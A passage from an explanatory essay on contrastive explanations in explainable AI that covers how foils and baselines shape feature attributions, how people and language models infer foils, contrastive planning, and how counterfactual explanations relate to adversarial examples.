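so the explanation compares P with every other outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. For the applicant, referral has a weight of 0.37 and approval only 0.03. Debt raises refusal's lead over approval by 3 points per 10,000, but with this weighting it counts for only 0.09. A year in the job lowers refusal's lead over referral by 1 point and counts for −0.37. Someone who wants to know why the model did not approve the loan would therefore get an answer mostly about referral.

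### The baseline is a second contrast

In the table, time in the job has a credit of −1 for refusal over referral, so one year in the job made a referral more likely than no time in the job would have. An applicant who wonders why one year was not enough needs a different comparison.

Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with a five-year-old account, no debt and four years in the job, who scores 10 for refusal, 12.5 for referral and 13 for approval. Refusal scores 3 points below approval for the baseline and 3 points above it for our applicant, and debt accounts for all 6 points of the change. Compared with referral, refusal goes from 2.5 points below to 0.5 above, and the shorter time in the job accounts for all 3 points. Our applicant's one year in the job now counts towards refusal because it is compared with four years instead of none.

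The baseline therefore corresponds to D in Gijsbers's "P rather than Q, because C rather than D". It does not replace Q, even if the baseline applicant got outcome Q. Both applicants have a refusal score of exactly 10, so there is no difference for an ordinary attribution of that score to explain. It assigns −4 to account age and +4 to debt, which sum to zero.

In models that are not weighted sums, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, and methods differ in how they divide these joint effects among the features. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, record each change in the output, and average over all possible orders. With either method, the credits add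 up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input. Both methods also work on the difference between the scores for P and Q, where each feature's credit is its credit for P minus its credit for Q.

Many Shapley methods average over a whole population of baselines. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) illustrate the effect with a toy model that hires only men who lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who lift badly, and 10 per cent are women who lift badly. For a hired man, a popular method called KernelSHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and 0.05 to being male, although the model requires both equally. Lifting gets more credit because most of the rejected applicants are men. It gets all the credit when the hired man is compared with a man who lifts badly, and half when he is compared with a woman who lifts badly, with the other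 half going to being male. The average for lifting is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Merrick and Taly prove that such an average equals the average of the attributions computed against each baseline. They conclude that people asking for an explanation should choose the baselines deliberately. If software gives a student's work a B+, for example, the natural comparison is with work that got an A−, not with all the work submitted.

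They tested this on a model of loan defaults, using a high-income borrower whose application it would reject. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00, while the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10. Compared with accepted applications only, the first three rose to between 0.02 and 0.03 and the number of accounts to 0.11, so the new comparison added three reasons but left the main one unchanged. The choice of baselines can matter much more when positive and negative credits cancel. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3 rentals for one prediction of 210, yet it was the most important feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

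*Contrast-CAT* (2025) offers some evidence that baselines from another class also work better in text classifiers. The method compares the model's internal activations for a text with its activations for reference texts. The paper's tests removed words in order of their supposed importance and observed the effect on the model. By this measure, attributions were best when the reference texts came from different classes and worst when they came from the same class.

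### Which alternative a feature counts against

A feature can favour the fact over one foil and make no difference to another. To measure this, Jacovi and colleagues remove something from the input or from the network's internal representation of it, and compare the following share before and after:

p_P / (p_P + p_Q)

With a softmax, this share depends only on s_P − s_Q, so the other outcomes' scores do not affect it. Jacovi and colleagues also project the internal representation onto w_P − w_Q, the difference between the last layer's weights for the two outcomes. This removes everything in the representation that does not distinguish P from Q, but it does not change s_P − s_Q and so does not change the share.

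Jacovi and colleagues experimented with a language model trained to decide whether a first statement entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Such models tend to predict entailment when all the main words of the second statement also occur in the first. The researchers removed every direction in the model's internal representation from which a linear classifier could detect this overlap. Entailment's share fell by 0.433 against neutral, but by only 0.006 against contradiction. They also inserted negations into statements without changing their meaning. The negations favoured contradiction over entailment by 0.195 and over neutral by 0.051.

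In another experiment, the model had to identify which of 27 professions a biography described. Removing information about gender had the largest effect on "paralegal rather than attorney", at 0.804, followed by "professor rather than teacher", at 0.225. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. The model thus uses gender to separate two jobs whose biographies are otherwise similar, which an attribution for "paralegal" alone would not show.

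Hiding only names and pronouns lowered the share for paralegal by 10.5 percentage points against attorney, 1.2 against accountant and 0.02 against composer. The smallest figure is hard to interpret because the share hardly moves when P is far ahead of Q. For example, if the lead falls from 8 points to 5, the share falls by only 0.6 percentage points. Names and pronouns may therefore affect the difference between the scores for paralegal and composer even though hiding them barely changes the share. Measuring the log odds directly would avoid this problem.

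### Explaining the next word

A language model selects each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, so explaining why it produced one word involves a huge number of comparisons. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". Asking why GPT-2 produced "barking" rather than the foil "crying" makes "dog" important, while using "walking" as the foil makes "stop" important.

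Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. The simplest erases one input word at a time and measures how much more this lowers the output for the actual word than for the foil. The other two use gradients to estimate such effects without rerunning the model for every word.

The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where "Katherine" requires "herself". Each method ranked the input words by importance, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right word, so a perfect method would score 1. On pairs like this one, naming the foil raised the erasure method's score for GPT-2 from 0.764 to 0.964. But on pairs such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and "Phillip was lifting this mice", it lowered the score from 0.628 to 0.352. The relevant word in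 those pairs, "this", comes immediately before the prediction, and ordinary attributions tend to credit that position anyway. Contrastive methods gained most when the relevant word was further back.

This test compares explanations with English grammar, so a faithful explanation would score badly if GPT-2 used other clues. Yin and Neubig also studied simulatability. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate words, and had to say which word GPT-2 preferred. Across 4,000 answers, they were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 63.1 or 64.0 per cent with ordinary explanations, and 64.6 or 65.6 per cent with contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations had an estimated advantage of 1.5 percentage points over ordinary ones (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of explanation.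 The benefit is small, even though contrastive explanations should suit a choice between two words.

Choosing a foil also does not determine which text should get the credit. Once a model has written several words, those words are part of the input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating credit assigned to those earlier words as an answer to a question about the user's prompt.

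Researchers who study the internals of language models often use a score difference too. They disable or replace one component and measure how much the right answer's lead over a particular wrong answer changes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same kind of contrast to model failures by pairing the token where an answer went wrong with one that would have led to a better continuation.

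### Differences of scores and differences of probabilities

Taking the difference between two probabilities instead of two scores can undo the contrast. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Unheard Alternative*, a study of systems that translate English speech into French, Italian and Spanish text. A speaker who says "I was curious" gives no grammatical sign of gender, but an Italian translation normally needs either "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). To find which parts of the recording determine which word the system chooses, they silenced random parts and measured the effect on the probabilities of the two words.

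Suppose the system gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.9 and "curioso" 0.002, and silencing part of the recording halves both. That part matters for producing the word "curious" in either gender, but has no effect on the choice of gender. Scoring by the difference in probabilities still gives it 0.45 − 0.001 = 0.449, almost the same as an ordinary attribution, because the foil's probability is too small to matter. The share that Jacovi and colleagues use does not change, so under their method the part scores zero.

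The experiments show the same pattern. Across 975 words in the French translations, maps based on the difference of probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary attribution maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the share. Conti and colleagues then deleted the parts of each recording that the maps marked as most important, to see whether the system still produced either form of the word. It produced one of the forms for fewer than 20 per cent of the words after they deleted 2 per cent of the recording using the difference of probabilities, but for more than 30 per cent even after they deleted 20 per cent using the share.

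Deleting the 5 per cent ranked most important by the share also changed over 70 per cent of the surviving feminine words to masculine. Masculine words changed much less often, levelling off at about 30 per cent. Conti and colleagues suggest that the system may use the masculine by default, in which case no sound would be responsible for it and deleting sounds could not reverse it. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that the contrastive maps most often highlight the word "I", which has no gender in English but refers to the speaker, whose voice can be heard in it.

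### When a foil changes little

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence against the value of contrastive attribution. Researchers often defend contrastive explanations by arguing that people explain things this way. Eberle and colleagues tested this with 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators marked the words that explained why the person was, say, a nurse, and others marked the words that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography for each question.

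Annotators whose question included a foil agreed with those whose question had none about as well as annotators who answered the same question agreed with each other. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. But the contrastive answers averaged four words instead of eight. For one surgeon, annotators marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil, probably because a physician has one too. This suggests that the foil helped people select from reasons they would have given anyway. However, only the contrastive annotators went through a preliminary round with clear guidelines, which could also have made them more selective.

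Eberle and colleagues then compared ordinary and contrastive attributions for three kinds of language model, each in three sizes. They used score differences, so the problem with probabilities does not apply. The table gives the range of correlations between the two kinds of attribution across the three sizes.

| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
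| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

Contrastive attributions also did not resemble people's contrastive answers more closely than ordinary attributions did. Agreement differed by at most 0.06 across all occupations. This seriously weakens the argument for preferring contrastive attributions on the grounds that they are closer to human explanations.

The two kinds of attribution should rank features the same way if the foil's credits are close to zero or are the negatives of the fact's. The second condition is likely to hold in a classifier with two outcomes, because each training example changes the last layer's weights for the two outcomes by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start near zero, they end up nearly opposite, so s_Q is close to −s_P and the difference between the scores is about twice s_P. Eberle and colleagues found almost perfect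 agreement (0.99) between the two kinds of attribution in models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They suspect that an ordinary attribution is already contrastive when there is only one alternative.

With more outcomes, under plain gradient descent, the changes to the last layer's weights still add up to zero across all outcomes. The scores therefore add up to nearly zero, so each score roughly equals its average lead over all the outcomes. An ordinary attribution is then approximately an answer to "why P rather than the average alternative?" This may be why ordinary attributions work better in practice than we would expect from the argument about shifting the scores. It could also help explain the lower correlations for T5, which writes its answer as a word from a large vocabulary instead of using a new last layer trained only on the classes. Eberle and colleagues did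 not test this.

They did find that ordinary and contrastive attributions were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. For RoBERTa, the correlation between certainty and similarity was between 0.6 and 0.73 with one of the attribution methods. They also warn that their classes may have been too few and too different for a foil to matter much. A foil should matter most when the same features support both outcomes, as they do for refusal and referral in the lending model. With a baseline of zero, account age, debt and time in the job get credits of 6, 4 and 0 for refusal, and 6, 4 and 1 for referral. Subtracting one list from the other leaves only time in the job.

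## How the foil is chosen

An explainer must know that the applicant is asking about referral before subtracting the credits for referral from those for refusal, and people seldom say which alternative they have in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the implied foil is only part of everything that did not happen, but a bare "why?" does not show which part.

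A wrong guess about the foil can make a true answer useless. In *Explainable AI* (2017), someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window and is told that he was hot. This doesn't help a person who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

Foils also differ in kind. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish four types of explanatory question, one of which has no foil. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives examples of the other three. "Why is the sky blue rather than red?" is a property contrast, "Why is a car red, while a bus is yellow?" is an object contrast, and "Why was the water liquid yesterday but solid today?" is a time contrast. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) credit such distinctions to the psychologist Denis Hilton and to Van Bouwel and Weber.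 They also list norm contrasts, which compare an event with what normally happens or ought to happen.

A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may be comparing the refusal with an approval, with her neighbour's approval, with her own approval last year, or with how lenders usually treat people like her. Methods that explain classifiers mostly choose a foil from the model's other outputs, which assumes that she means the first comparison.

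Norm theory, a psychological account of what makes events seem abnormal, suggests that people ask why something happened when it surprises them, and that the foil is the more normal outcome they expected. But what they expected before the event may differ from the alternatives that come to mind once they know what happened.

### How people infer the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg tested which of these guides people's choice of foil. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five short scenarios. Each vignette described an event, such as Sally opening a window, and came with three alternatives to it, such as another person acting, the same person doing something else, or nothing happening. Two hundred participants in the United States, in four groups of about 50, each read all 15 vignettes. One group read a why-question about the event and chose the alternative they thought the asker had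 in mind. Each of the other groups answered a different question about the same alternatives, and the table shows how well their answers predicted the first group's choices.

| Question put to the group | Correlation with choice of foil | Variation explained | Predicts individual choices better than treating the alternatives as equally likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% | Yes |
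| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% | Yes |
| What could happen next? (asked without revealing the event) | 0.58 | 33% | No |

Besch and Gerstenberg call the first predictor hindsight expectation. It was the only one with a clear positive effect in a model that combined all three. They explain the result with a version of the window scenario in which Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may infer that she was hot too or wanted to help Frank, so the obvious alternative for her was to turn on the air conditioning.

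The evidence for hindsight is good but has some weaknesses. "What could have happened instead?" is close to a definition of a foil, so similar wording may account for part of the high correlation. The question is also about what was possible, not what the asker expected. Answers to it correlated at 0.86 with answers about what could happen next, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Participants chose from alternatives that the researchers had written, and were told to assume that the asker knew as much as they did, whereas a lender and an applicant usually know very different things.

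Besch and Gerstenberg asked four language models the same questions, 50 times for each vignette. Llama-3.1-70B's most common foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing among three options would match in about 5.

The models did worse at matching how people's answers were distributed. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, which is high when a model rarely chooses a foil that many people chose. One half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half, while the models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. All four models did worse than choosing each option equally often, which would have scored ln 3, or about 1.10, probably because they gave nearly the same answer every time, even where people disagreed. The models' choices of foil were also less closely related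 to their own answers about what could have happened instead than people's were. Those answers explained 37 per cent of the variation in foil choice for GPT-5.2 and 3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 67 per cent for people.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in their answers, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with stronger models. The results therefore don't show how well a current chatbot would infer a foil in conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

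### Rules that fix the foil

Most explanation methods choose the foil by a rule instead of inferring which one the asker means, and each rule depends on an assumption about the asker.

| Foil | Assumption | For the refused loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up, which has the second-highest score | She ranks the alternatives as the model does | Referral |
| The outcome that the smallest change of input would produce | The easiest outcome to reach is the one she has in mind | Referral or approval, depending on the units |
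| The outcome that the institution considers favourable | Everyone wants the same outcome | Approval |
| The outcome she states | She knows which outcomes are possible | Whichever she names |
| The outcome that another model predicts she has in mind | She thinks like the people whose answers trained that model | Probably approval |
| Every possible alternative | A long answer is better than an answer to the wrong question | Both |

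*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets the user choose the foil, though the paper's experiments always used the runner-up. The method collects or generates cases similar to the actual one, labels them with the model's outputs, and trains a small decision tree to separate the foil from every other outcome. It then finds the foil leaf that is the fewest decisions away from the actual case's leaf. The explanation consists of the decisions that lead to the foil leaf but not to the actual case's leaf. Distance therefore determines which route to the foil the explanation describes, not which outcome is the foil. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, explanations averaged 1.33 decisions, though for some diabetes patients the method found no difference to report.

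Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the runner-up may not be the contrast the user wants. The runner-up is a good guess for people who rank the outcomes as the model does, but they would have expected the refusal and have the least reason to ask about it. If surprise prompts people to ask why, the runner-up will tend to be a poor guess for those who ask.

Using the favourable outcome as the foil works better for loans, where most applicants presumably want the same thing. The integer program by Ustun and colleagues has this choice built in, since it has only two outcomes and one of them is desirable. But the rule doesn't determine a foil for a model that sorts patients into three types of disease or biographies into professions.

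Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, takes the foil from the question instead of choosing one. These agents act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so the reasons for an action can be listed and then filtered using the foil. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen, a shop or the office of its colleague Ann. It fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question adds "instead of a colleague's card", only two parts remain: the agent's own card was available, and it prefers using its own.

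When the user states no foil, Winikoff's method finds every valid one, roughly every action the agent could have taken instead at that point, and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. Going to the shop is a valid foil here, and by Winikoff's definitions the answer for that foil alone contains all six reasons, so leaving the foil unstated does not shorten the explanation in this example. Deriving foils automatically does not always have this effect. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021), which studies systems that weigh arguments against one another, finds that its running example gets the same explanations whether someone states the foil or the method derives it.

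### Replanning with the user's foil

A user who states a foil gives the system something to work with. Researchers have developed this approach for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, use four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan has some feature rather than another.
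2. The system turns the foil into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem, and the same planner solves the new problem.
4. The user compares the two plans and may add another constraint.

In their example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six points arranged in a ring. Jerry has to carry a pallet from point 3 to point 6, and the plan sends it through points 4 and 5, which takes 9 units of time. If the user thinks Jerry shouldn't drive from point 4 to point 5, the planner must find a plan without that step. Jerry's only other route takes 16 units, so the new plan has to include this detour or reorganise the work. Because the original plan was the fastest possible, the comparison shows how much time, if any, the user's suggestion would add. But planners don't always find the best plan, and if the forced alternative turns out to be better,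 the user was right to object.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) specifies what to report: the actions that stay the same, those removed, those added, and the difference in cost. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to a wider class of planning problems, using a car as an example.

A system can answer "why P rather than Q?" by keeping the starting situation and the goal the same, forcing Q, and reporting the consequences by its own standards. This would explain little about the lending model's decision, because forcing an approval would show only that approval scores 3 points less than refusal. Forcing Q in a plan is more informative because the rest of the plan has to change around it.

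*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the same idea to a program that schedules nurses. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty for breaking policies. If someone asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off and solves the problem again. The new schedule breaks the policy that her days off should start on a Saturday, and the program gives this as the explanation.

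The method is less reliable when the search is hard. Someone also asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February. The program searches for a schedule that puts him there, stops at a time limit, and uses the last schedule it found, in which another nurse, Yanni, loses her preferred shift. It outputs the explanation that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search can't establish, and adds a note that other schedules might break different policies. The choice of Yanni was arbitrary, so a manager who took the explanation literally could think Howard's day shift depended on her.

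Krarup and colleagues also studied which questions people ask about plans. Fifteen participants watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". The researchers classed 151 of the questions, or 90 per cent, as contrastive, but in 92 of them the foil is simply not-P, which any why-question can have. The largest group, with 75 questions, has the form "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", and another 17 ask why an action is missing rather than present. Only 35 fall into the category that compares an action with a particular different action. The study shows that people ask "why" about plans much more than "how" or "what", but it is weaker evidence that they have a specific alternative in mind.

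Stating a foil also requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary. Krarup and colleagues assume that both use the same names for actions and objects. They do not assume that the user has a complete alternative plan, because the user can start from a single step they object to.

### Predicting the user's foil

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) wanted the benefit of the user's foil without asking the user for it. They suggest that the foil could be the action professional guidelines recommend, where these exist. A doctor could then learn why the system prefers another drug to the standard one. Where there are no guidelines, they train a second model to predict what a person would choose.

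They had to select the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The expert model and the human model both score an exercise by a weighted sum of how well it matches the character's fitness, goals and preferences, but they use different weights. The expert model's weights come from a kinesiologist's choices, and the human model's weights come from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The fact is normally the exercise that the expert model scores highest. The foil is the exercise, other than the fact, that the human model scores highest.

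For Natalie, the fact is pilates and the foil is resistance training. To explain the difference, the system applies contrastive attribution to the expert model's scores. Pilates does better on flexibility, and resistance training does better on muscle building. GPT-4 turns these differences into a short text that notes the advantage of resistance training for muscle building and explains the advantage of pilates for flexibility.

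The human model is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks. Laypeople's choices varied a lot, and the model correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer only 69 per cent of the time. It is also designed to find the most likely mistake, so when the human and expert models rank the same exercise first, the foil is the human model's second choice. This happened 60 per cent of the time in a test on 50 new characters. The interface still presented the foil as what "many people" would choose, even if the model predicted that more people would make the AI's choice.

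In the main experiment, 628 participants first made five choices without help, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more without help. The last five choices measured learning, after adjusting for performance on the first five. The AI gave the best answer for 10 of the 14 characters and a wrong one for the other four. Overreliance is how often participants followed the AI when it was wrong.

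| Condition | Learning score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive explanation after the participant's own choice, which served as the foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive explanation with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation of the AI's choice | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

Participants learned significantly more with a predicted foil than with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). But the contrastive version also showed a second option and left out features on which the options did not differ. Explanations with a random foil did the same, so comparing them with the predicted-foil explanations better tests whether the choice of foil matters. The difference in learning between these two conditions was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise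 suits most characters to some extent, which may have made the random foils unusually good.

No condition used the expert model's runner-up as the foil, as many existing methods do. In a separate analysis, the predicted foil matched this runner-up about 63 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a predicted foil can teach people more than a one-sided explanation, but it did not test whether predicting the foil is better than taking the runner-up.

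Surprisingly, the participants' own choices did not make better foils than the predicted ones, even though they required no guessing. The difference between the two conditions was not significant, and timing may have hidden any benefit. Participants whose own choices served as foils received explanations only after committing themselves, and the explanations were one-sided when they had agreed with the AI. These participants also felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

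Predicted foils did not reduce overreliance, but the experiment was unlikely to show a reduction. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the human model's most likely mistake and used the second most likely mistake as the foil. Both options were wrong, so comparing them could not lead anyone to the right answer. A predicted foil might still help people catch errors when the foil is correct.

### When distance or the system decides

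Counterfactual methods look for the closest input, whereas Besch and Gerstenberg's participants seem to have chosen foils by what could have happened instead. This does not show that people reject the methods' idea of distance, because the experiment used people's own judgements of how similar two events were, while a counterfactual method measures the distance between two inputs. But the results give a reason not to let an untargeted search choose the foil. For the loan applicant, such a search can find the referral, and an applicant who has never heard of referrals can't have meant that outcome, however close it is.

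One can use hindsight to work out which outcome the applicant thinks could have happened, then use distance to find the closest input that produces it. The runner-up rule is a crude version of the first step. It picks the most probable outcome once the actual one is ruled out, which is a kind of hindsight, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of the applicant's.

Whoever chooses the foil controls which features the explanation mentions. A lender that would rather not discuss how it treats debt could explain every refusal by comparing it with a referral. Each explanation would be true but would mention only time in the job. Similarly, a company using the profession classifier that Jacovi and colleagues studied could pick "composer" as the foil for "paralegal" and report that names and pronouns had almost no effect.

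A well-meant choice of foil can also influence people's decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation displayed it. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones, so merely showing an alternative made it more attractive. Predicted foils also helped some participants more than others. With these foils, those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking had a learning score of 0.52, compared with 0.42 for the rest. A single model of the average person also works better for people with common misconceptions than for those with unusual ones, whose questions the explanation doesn't answer.

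An explanation that names its foil at least lets people notice this. If a lender says, "We refused your application rather than referring it to an officer because you have been in your job for only a year," the applicant can see that it has not explained why it didn't approve the loan, and she can ask about that. A lender that compares the refusal with an approval should also tell her that referral was possible, or she will not know to ask about it.

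## What a changed input shows about the model

Suppose the applicant asks why the model refused her rather than approving her, and the lender replies that it would have approved a debt of 9,000 instead of 20,000. She will probably conclude that her debt was the reason. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. The actual and the changed input differ only in the debt.
2. The model refuses the actual input and approves the changed one.
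3. So the debt made the difference between refusal and approval.
4. So the debt is why the model refused her rather than approving her.

Anyone who can run the model can check the first two statements. The other two are inferences. They are correct here because, in the formulas, only debt affects the gap between refusal and approval, but a valid changed input does not guarantee them in general.

### From a change to a reason

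If a model always gives the same output for the same input, only the change in input can account for a different outcome, but some parts of that change may have had no effect. For example, if the lender had instead pointed to the past applicant with a debt of 5,000 and a five-year-old account, the change in account age would have made no difference.

For this reason, Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reserves the word "counterfactual" for the closest input with a different output. He imagines two inputs that both lead to approval and are identical except that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender. Someone who saw only the more distant one would wrongly think gender mattered. The closest input cannot contain an unnecessary change like this, because undoing it would give a closer input with the same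 output. But most methods are heuristics, as Artelt and colleagues note, so they may not find the closest input. An explainer can instead check for unnecessary changes by testing every smaller combination of the changes, which takes two runs of the model if two features changed and 1,022 if ten did.

Even if every part of the change is needed for Q, some of it may have nothing to do with P. The earlier lender, for example, refuses everyone without a steady income. Gaining an income and savings brought approval, but the lack of savings had played no part in the refusal.

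### Other changes and other models

Another lender approves anyone with an income or savings of at least 30,000 and refuses everyone else. An applicant has an income of 20,000 and savings of 20,000. Raising either by 10,000 leads to approval, and the two changed inputs are equally close to the original if the distance treats both features alike. If she hears only about her income, she may conclude that her savings didn't matter. Freiesleben says that different counterfactual explanations of one decision are often incompatible, but these two are both true and conflict only if someone presents each as the whole reason.

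Even without ties, there can be multiple answers, because closeness can be measured in different ways. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. The output would change if this person were 35 and earned €65,000, or if they were 70 with the same income. The second input changes fewer features, but the first is closer once income and age are on comparable scales. Hinns and colleagues add that many methods do not search exhaustively, so a different random seed can produce a substantially different explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports widely varying explanations from ten algorithms for one person in an Australian credit dataset. A model's owner can therefore shape which counterfactuals people see, a power that Barocas, Selbst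 and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe as unchecked.

Equally accurate models can also yield different counterfactuals. Suppose every past applicant in the second lender's records had either both an income and savings of at least 30,000 or neither. A model that used only income would then fit the records as well as the lender's own model. Both models refuse the current applicant, but if her savings rose to 30,000, only the lender's model would approve her. The counterfactual is therefore true of the lender's model, but it does not show that the records support lending to people with high savings and low incomes.

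Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured such disagreement by retraining neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Retraining changed an average of 4.57 per cent of test predictions across four datasets. But on a breast cancer dataset, only 50 per cent of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid, probably because the method searches for inputs just across the decision boundary, where similar models disagree most. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals in regions with plenty of data are more likely to remain valid for other models but require larger changes to the input.

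### Explanations and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but makes a model err, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Attackers usually look for one by minimising the distance from a real input plus a penalty for missing the output they want. Wachter's method finds counterfactuals the same way. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove that for locally linear models, Wachter's method and standard attacks give the same solution at certain settings. If the result can be pixel changes that nobody can see, the search may not produce explanations.

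Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought it typically uses an unsuitable distance measure and describes an impossible world. Freiesleben argues that the two differ in kind. He imagines a classifier that correctly labels every input that has a correct label. It still has counterfactuals, such as the closest picture to a given "3" that it labels "9", but it has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A less important difference he proposes is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

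This account helps explain why the same search tends to give adversarial examples for images and useful explanations for tables of data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those with different labels are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, where the model is unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and methods for tables often include constraints that keep the changed input near real cases.

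Kieran Browne and Ben Swift argued that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they differ in whether the features mean something to people. Freiesleben replies that researchers have produced adversarial examples for tabular data and apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. However, he defines a counterfactual *explanation* as a presentation of a counterfactual that a person can understand, so meaning matters in his account too. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) draws a similar distinction, requiring a counterfactual to be realistic and its changes to be perceptible.

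In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) accept Freiesleben's test of misclassification but note that the usual algorithms for explanation and attack do not apply it. In their experiments, the choice of model and distance measure often mattered more than whether the algorithm was designed for explanation or attack. Accurate models that resist small disturbances gave less adversarial results. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) similarly reports that attacking robust image classifiers produces meaningful changes. If the same search gives meaningful changes for one model and meaningless ones for another, the meaningless changes are evidence about the second model.

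Misclassification is therefore a poor reason to reject an explanation of a *model*. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. Pets have nothing to do with whether she will repay, so this is an adversarial example. It also shows that the model's decision depends on the number of pets, which someone contesting the decision would want to know. Freiesleben agrees that misclassified counterfactuals can be useful for contesting decisions and finding bugs. An invisible pattern of pixels changed the model's output just as the pets did, but people can't state the pattern or apply it to another picture.

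### Regions without real cases

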